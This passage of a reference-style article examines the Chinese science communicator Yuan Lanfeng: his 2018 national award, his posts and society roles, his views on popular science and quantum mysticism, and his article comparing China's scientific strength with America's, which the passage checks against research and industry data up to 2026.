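Follower counts are lower and easier to interpret. Yuan had nearly 2 million followers on Weibo in January 2019, according to USTC, and Shanghai Daily gave about the same figure that June. The Bilibili channel had 140,000 followers, but it was only a month old. All these counts are more than seven years old and are a poor guide to the size of Yuan's audience in 2026.

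### The 2018 science communication award

When the series had been running for a year, Yuan was named one of the ten science communicators of the year in a national award scheme, "The Popular Science of China 2018" (典赞·2018科普中国). The China Association for Science and Technology, the national umbrella body for scientific societies, organised the awards with the publisher of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. The ceremony took place at the newspaper's offices on 16 January 2019.

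According to USTC, the selection was nationwide, and candidates had to be authoritative, easy to understand and creative in form. The award is fairly strong evidence of Yuan's standing, since only ten people received it and the organisers were outside his university. It also shows official approval, since the organisers were a state-backed association and a party newspaper, and their choice reflects what they valued in a science communicator as well as what audiences liked.

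In its account of the award, USTC mentions the Weibo articles, the Big Bell Test and the video series together, but does not say which of them persuaded the judges.

### Posts and activities since 2019

By 2020 Yuan also held offices in several societies alongside his university job. The biographical note below his July 2020 commentary on the Mozi Salon's website lists them, and a China Daily article from that September confirms his position at USTC.

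| Position | Date recorded |
|---|---|
| Associate researcher, Hefei microscale centre, USTC | September 2020 |
| President, 科技与战略风云学会 (a society for science, technology and strategy) | July 2020 |
| Presenter, 科技袁人 | July 2020 |
| Standing committee member, Anhui Association for Science and Technology | July 2020 |
| Executive council member, China Youth New Media Association | July 2020 |

China Daily translates the same rank more loosely as "associate professor." Yuan's research rank was still the same fourteen years after he returned to USTC, by which time he had received an award and made a successful video series.

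The society Yuan was president of probably runs 风云之声 (Fengyun zhi Sheng, "the voice of Fengyun"), the WeChat account that carries many of his articles. Both names contain 风云, literally "wind and clouds". If the society does run the account, Yuan was in charge of the organisation behind it, though he did not necessarily edit it himself.

An article from September 2020 is one example of how the account promoted him. China Daily had asked scientists about a speech by President Xi Jinping on scientific development, and it quoted Yuan last, giving his comments on science teaching only a few short paragraphs. 风云之声 republished the whole article with a Chinese translation, under a headline about Yuan's call for better science education in schools. USTC's popular science website then copied it from there.

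Halfway through a paragraph, the translation mistakenly changes a plant scientist's name from Guo Rui to Guo Guangchang, the name of a well-known Chinese billionaire. Yuan may never have checked this text, but the account evidently did not take the care he demanded for his own subtitles.

These positions may have changed by 2026. Yuan's work was still winning recognition after 2020, as the Ministry of Science and Technology chose his book for its 2022 list. USTC helped submit the book, which suggests a continuing connection with the university. Neither fact establishes his current rank, whether he still leads the society, or whether 科技袁人 still has new episodes.

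## What does Yuan argue about popular science and China's scientific standing?

Yuan thinks most popular science fails in one of two ways. Specialists write accurately, but he told 杨 and 刘 that specialists' articles read like research paper abstracts, so only people who already know the subject can follow them. Writers chasing online traffic are easy to follow, but they oversimplify or make things up. Yuan calls the specialists' work 有科没普, roughly "science that isn't popular", and the other kind 有普没科, "popular but not science". He sees a large gap between them and says he began writing to fill it.

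In 2019 he gave Shanghai Daily a slightly different account, saying that insiders cannot explain complex theories and ordinary people lack channels for information. Figures in the same article make a shortage of channels seem unlikely. The science ministry counted more than 310 million participants in over 21,000 activities during that year's National Science and Technology Week. That is nearly 15,000 people per activity, so the total probably includes online audiences, but official channels were clearly plentiful. Yuan's complaint about the quality of explanations is more convincing.

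### Entanglement as mysticism

The example Yuan remembers best is quantum entanglement. He told 杨 and 刘 that friends and relatives had forwarded him articles claiming that entanglement proves particles are conscious, that it destroys our understanding of the world, or that people can practise "quantum meditation". He did not know whether to laugh or cry. Yuan considers entanglement a mature concept that physicists predicted and confirmed by experiment long ago.

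A short calculation supports him. Suppose two photons share the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, where 0 and 1 stand for horizontal and vertical polarisation. If two stations measure polarisation along axes at an angle θ to each other, their results agree with probability cos²θ. They always agree at 0°, agree half the time at 45° and never agree at 90°. This probability depends only on the state and the angle, and automatic detectors give these results with nobody in the room. The correlations are still strange, because Bell tests rule out the everyday explanation that each photon carries predetermined results, but nothing in them suggests a mind.

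### What Yuan took from Hoffmann

Yuan credits his ideal of accurate but lively explanation largely to Roald Hoffmann, his postdoctoral supervisor. According to 杨 and 刘, Hoffmann taught that a good theory is as simple as possible, and that a theorist who has removed every unnecessary part can trust that each remaining part describes something essential.

Hoffmann's best-known work is an example. With Robert Woodward, he found rules for how a chain of carbon atoms closes into a ring. The two ends must twist as they join. When heat drives the reaction, they twist in the same direction if the chain has four mobile electrons and in opposite directions if it has six. Light reverses both results. A full quantum calculation would include every electron in the molecule, but a chemist using these rules only has to count the mobile ones.

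Yuan concluded that every scientific principle can be understood, and that anyone who truly understands one can explain it to others. He calls this the basic belief behind his work. It goes further than Hoffmann's advice, which is about theories. Researchers can test a simplified theory against experiments, but whether an explanation succeeds also depends on what the audience already knows and how much effort they will make.

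Yuan partly allows for this. He says that a clear explanation sometimes needs to present ideas in a different order than textbooks do, and that years of teaching have helped him. He also writes for a particular audience, which he calls 社会中坚, roughly "the backbone of society". His belief is easier to defend for educated, motivated readers than for everyone.

When accuracy and liveliness conflict, Yuan chooses accuracy, which he says is better than making a mistake. This preference was one source of his disagreements with the director Zhu Wei over topical episodes. It makes particular sense because most of his viewers cannot check what he tells them about quantum physics.

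### Why he does not try to convert opponents

Yuan once asked specialists to help him find the errors in theories by amateur scientists (民科). He told 杨 and 刘 that even a clear analysis of the errors had no effect on the amateurs. He concluded that some opponents have political or emotional motives and that others cannot recognise reliable information.

He therefore advises science communicators never to make persuading a particular person their goal, because that person then decides whether they have succeeded, and they will often feel defeated. Yuan considers himself successful if he improves the way some of his audience think.

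This advice is sensible for someone with a large audience, because a public reply can help onlookers even when the opponent ignores it. But a communicator who follows it may treat an informed critic as another hopeless case. Yuan came close to this in his 2020 commentary on quantum networks, when he attributed a common objection to 民科.

### Rewards for scientists and more science in schools

Yuan wants more scientists to address the public, but he thinks praise alone will not persuade them. He told 杨 and 刘 that scientists who do so should receive real benefits from the government, companies or the public, such as funding or credit in academic evaluations. He accepts that science communication is a public service, but expects more scientists to take part if they benefit. He thinks the most important step is to establish the principle that they should be rewarded.

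How universities judge this work may matter more than Yuan suggests. Rewarding scientists by the number of views would encourage the traffic-chasing he criticises, while using only expert reviewers might lead to more articles that only experts can read. His proposal does not include a way to judge whether an explanation is both accurate and widely understood.

Yuan's other proposal is that primary and middle schools should strengthen mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and make children curious about them, as he told China Daily in September 2020. Education reforms tend to reduce the teaching of these subjects because they are abstract and difficult for young pupils. Yuan thinks this damages the future supply of scientists. He also wants a curriculum that develops the ability to innovate, new university courses in basic and interdisciplinary science, and new ways to attract talented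 people into basic research.

More teaching does not always make pupils more curious, since a heavier course load can put them off a subject. Yuan comments only briefly and does not explain how schools should increase both teaching and curiosity.

### The article comparing China with the United States

Yuan's most widely shared article is 《中国科技实力正以多快的加速度逼近美国》 (roughly, "How quickly is China's scientific and technological strength accelerating toward America's?"). It was circulating by June 2019, when 杨 and 刘 quoted its central claim that China's scientific and technological level was the highest in its history and that China led the world's second group, behind only the United States. They write that Yuan cites a great deal of authoritative data, but they do not list his indicators or their values.

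The historical part of the claim is weaker than it sounds, because knowledge accumulates and almost every country is at its scientific peak today in absolute terms. Relative to the rest of the world, China may have stood higher in the centuries when it led in printing and gunpowder.

The comparison with America is more informative, and figures from the period show how someone could argue for it. Let *r* be China's score on some measure divided by the American score. Then *r* shows how close China is to America, its yearly change is the speed of approach, and a change in that speed is the acceleration in Yuan's title. A ranking for a single year cannot show acceleration, which requires speeds at two times.

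Spending on research and development (R&D) gives a high value of *r*. *美媒:中国正以惊人速度成为科技超级大国* (田, 2018), a Chinese version of a Washington Post article, reports figures from the US government's Science and Engineering Indicators. In 2015 China accounted for 21% of world R&D spending and the United States for 26%, so *r* was about 0.81. Chinese spending had grown by 18% a year since 2000 and American spending by 4%. At those rates *r* rose by about 13% a year, from about 0.12 in 2000. China was catching up very fast, but one average for the whole period cannot show whether the pace was increasing.

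The result also depends on the currency conversion. In *How China Is Rapidly Narrowing Its Technological Gaps*, Wong and Zhao (2017) put China's 2015 R&D spending at US$220 billion. The United States spent roughly $500 billion, which makes *r* only about 0.44. The American report adjusts for lower prices in China, whereas Wong and Zhao's figure appears to use the exchange rate.

The value based on research papers was lower still. The Nature Index counts articles in selected leading journals and divides the credit for each among its authors, so a paper with ten authors, six of them in China, adds 0.6 to China's score. Xu (2016) reported in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily that China ranked second in 2015, with about a third of the American score.

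China therefore came second on all these measures, which supports the claim that it led everyone except the United States. It is less clear that there was a distinct "second group", because China was close behind the leader where *r* was 0.81 but far behind where *r* was one third.

All these figures are national totals. In 2015 China had more than four times as many people as the United States, so its Nature Index score was a third of the American score in total but only about one thirteenth per person. Yuan's claim is reasonable as a statement about a country's total strength, but it does not mean that a typical Chinese laboratory or company was better than its counterpart in Germany or Japan.

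### Critics and Yuan's reply

杨 and 刘 report that people continued to dispute and mock the article online, but name no critics. In May 2018, Yuan answered this kind of criticism in an opinion piece for the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The United States had just banned the sale of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, and many people took the ban as proof that China's technological progress was an illusion.

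In *中国科技,别吹上天莫贬入地* ("Don't praise Chinese technology to the skies or trample it into the ground", 2018), Yuan first criticises boasting. His example is Yin Zhiyao, founder of the Chinese company AMEC. Articles kept announcing that Yin's return to China had thrown Americans into panic and that China had mastered the most advanced chips. But AMEC makes etching machines for chipmakers, not chips. Etching is one of many steps in chip production, and Yuan says China was behind in many of the others and had nothing at all in some. AMEC repeatedly asked websites to remove the stories, but they reappeared in new forms.

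Yuan also disputes the view that all Chinese achievements are propaganda. He lists several fields in which he thinks China led the world, including the malaria drug artemisinin, hybrid rice, supercomputers and quantum communication. He compares his opponents' standard to calling a country worthless at the Olympics unless it wins every gold medal. If China led in 100 of 1,000 fields of technology and the United States led in 800, he argues, the normal reaction would be to admit the gap and keep working. He says many people instead deny either China's lead in its fields or the United States' lead in the others.

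His examples vary in strength. Chinese researchers discovered artemisinin and developed hybrid rice in the 1970s, so these achievements are weak evidence of China's position in 2018. Yuan also ranks two Chinese supercomputers first and second and the American machine Titan third. By then Titan had fallen to fifth on the standard TOP500 list, behind a Swiss and a Japanese machine, and a month later a new American computer took first place. Quantum communication is a better example because China launched the first quantum science satellite in 2016 and opened a long secure link between Beijing and Shanghai in 2017.

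Yuan uses invented numbers in the 1,000-field comparison only to show that two countries can both have strengths. They could not serve as a real measure, because the result would depend on how technology was divided into fields, and chipmaking could count as one field or as dozens. The ZTE case also showed that weakness in a single important field can stop a company that is strong in others.

Yuan attributes both boasting and dismissal to ignorance and laziness, and says their readers only want to hear the same good news again. Some sceptics were well informed, though his description may fit many online posts. *The Western Illusion of Chinese Innovation*, a July 2018 Project Syndicate commentary by the Fudan University economist Zhang Jun, describes China as "nowhere near the technological frontier" despite rapid progress and heavy spending on research. Zhang was arguing with Western observers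 and does not mention Yuan. The two views are partly compatible, since a country can lead the second group and still be far behind the first. They differ mainly in that Yuan stresses how quickly the gap is closing, while Zhang stresses how large it remains.

### How the claim looks in 2026

By research volume, China now ranks higher than Yuan claimed. Springer Nature's *Global Research Pulse* describes China as the largest contributor to global research output, though that measure includes weak papers as well as strong ones.

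The Nature Index counts only selected journals, which filters out much of the weaker work. China led its 2026 rankings, ahead of the United States and Germany, according to the Hunan government's *China Remains World's Top Contributor to High-quality Research* (2026). China's score rose 22.4% between 2024 and 2025, and no other top-ten country had double-digit growth.

These figures also give a rough answer to the question in Yuan's title. In 2015, according to Xu, China's score rose by 4.8% and the American score fell by 4.5%, which moved *r* from about 0.30 to 0.33. In 2025 *r* was above 1, and since American growth was below 10%, *r* must have risen by at least 0.1 that year. On this measure, China did gain on the United States at an increasing rate, and then overtook it. The comparison is imperfect because the index covered four main subjects in 2016 and covers seven now.

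Publication in a good journal is only partial evidence of quality, because it does not show whether other researchers find the work useful. Citations measure this more directly. In the American indicators that 田 reports, the United States still led on citations, but China was catching up. In *The Coming Technology Picture*, Wang (2023), an international relations specialist at Peking University, counted citations among the measures on which China had taken a leading role worldwide. He nevertheless judged that the United States kept critical advantages overall.

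In industry, Yuan's picture of a strong second place has lasted better. ITIF's *Wake Up, America* (2023) concludes that China had passed the United States in total innovation output but not in proportion to its size. ITIF is a Washington think tank that wants a stronger American response to China, so it has some reason to stress Chinese success. Even so, its later study of ten advanced industries found a mixed picture, which Voice of America's *中国科技创新进展“惊人”* (2024) summarises:

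| China's position in 2024 | Industries |
|---|---|
| Ahead | nuclear power |
| Level with the leaders | electric vehicles and batteries |
| Close to the lead | robots, displays, artificial intelligence, quantum computing |
| Behind | semiconductors, machine tools, chemicals, biotechnology |

ITIF expected China to reach or come close to the frontier in most advanced industries within 10 to 20 years. It found very rapid progress everywhere except in semiconductors, where export controls had slowed China. The study is two years old and China may have advanced since, but leading in research papers did not bring an equal lead in every industry.

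### Can an advocate be impartial?

Yuan is a scientist himself and has openly stated his interest in how people answer these questions. He told 杨 and 刘 that Chinese scientists receive far less public recognition than they deserve and that popular science should correct this. Colleagues send people who ask about China's scientific level to his article, and he said he was glad to have helped improve the scientific community's public image.

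This aim need not distort his judgement. If the public underrates Chinese science, accurate information will improve its image, and the later publication figures suggest that people who mocked his article did underrate Chinese science. But a communicator who wants to improve that image has a motive to leave out accurate information that would make Chinese science look worse.

Yuan argues that people should neither belittle China's science nor inflate it. In the Global Times article he adds that only the facts, not praise or criticism, can make a view correct. He follows this rule when he describes China's weaknesses in chipmaking and attacks stories that flatter the country. But there he blames the media and treats the engineer in the story as their victim. Criticising exaggeration by Chinese scientists themselves would be a harder test. Yuan's 2015 column described his own university's teleportation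 experiment more favourably than the researchers' paper did.
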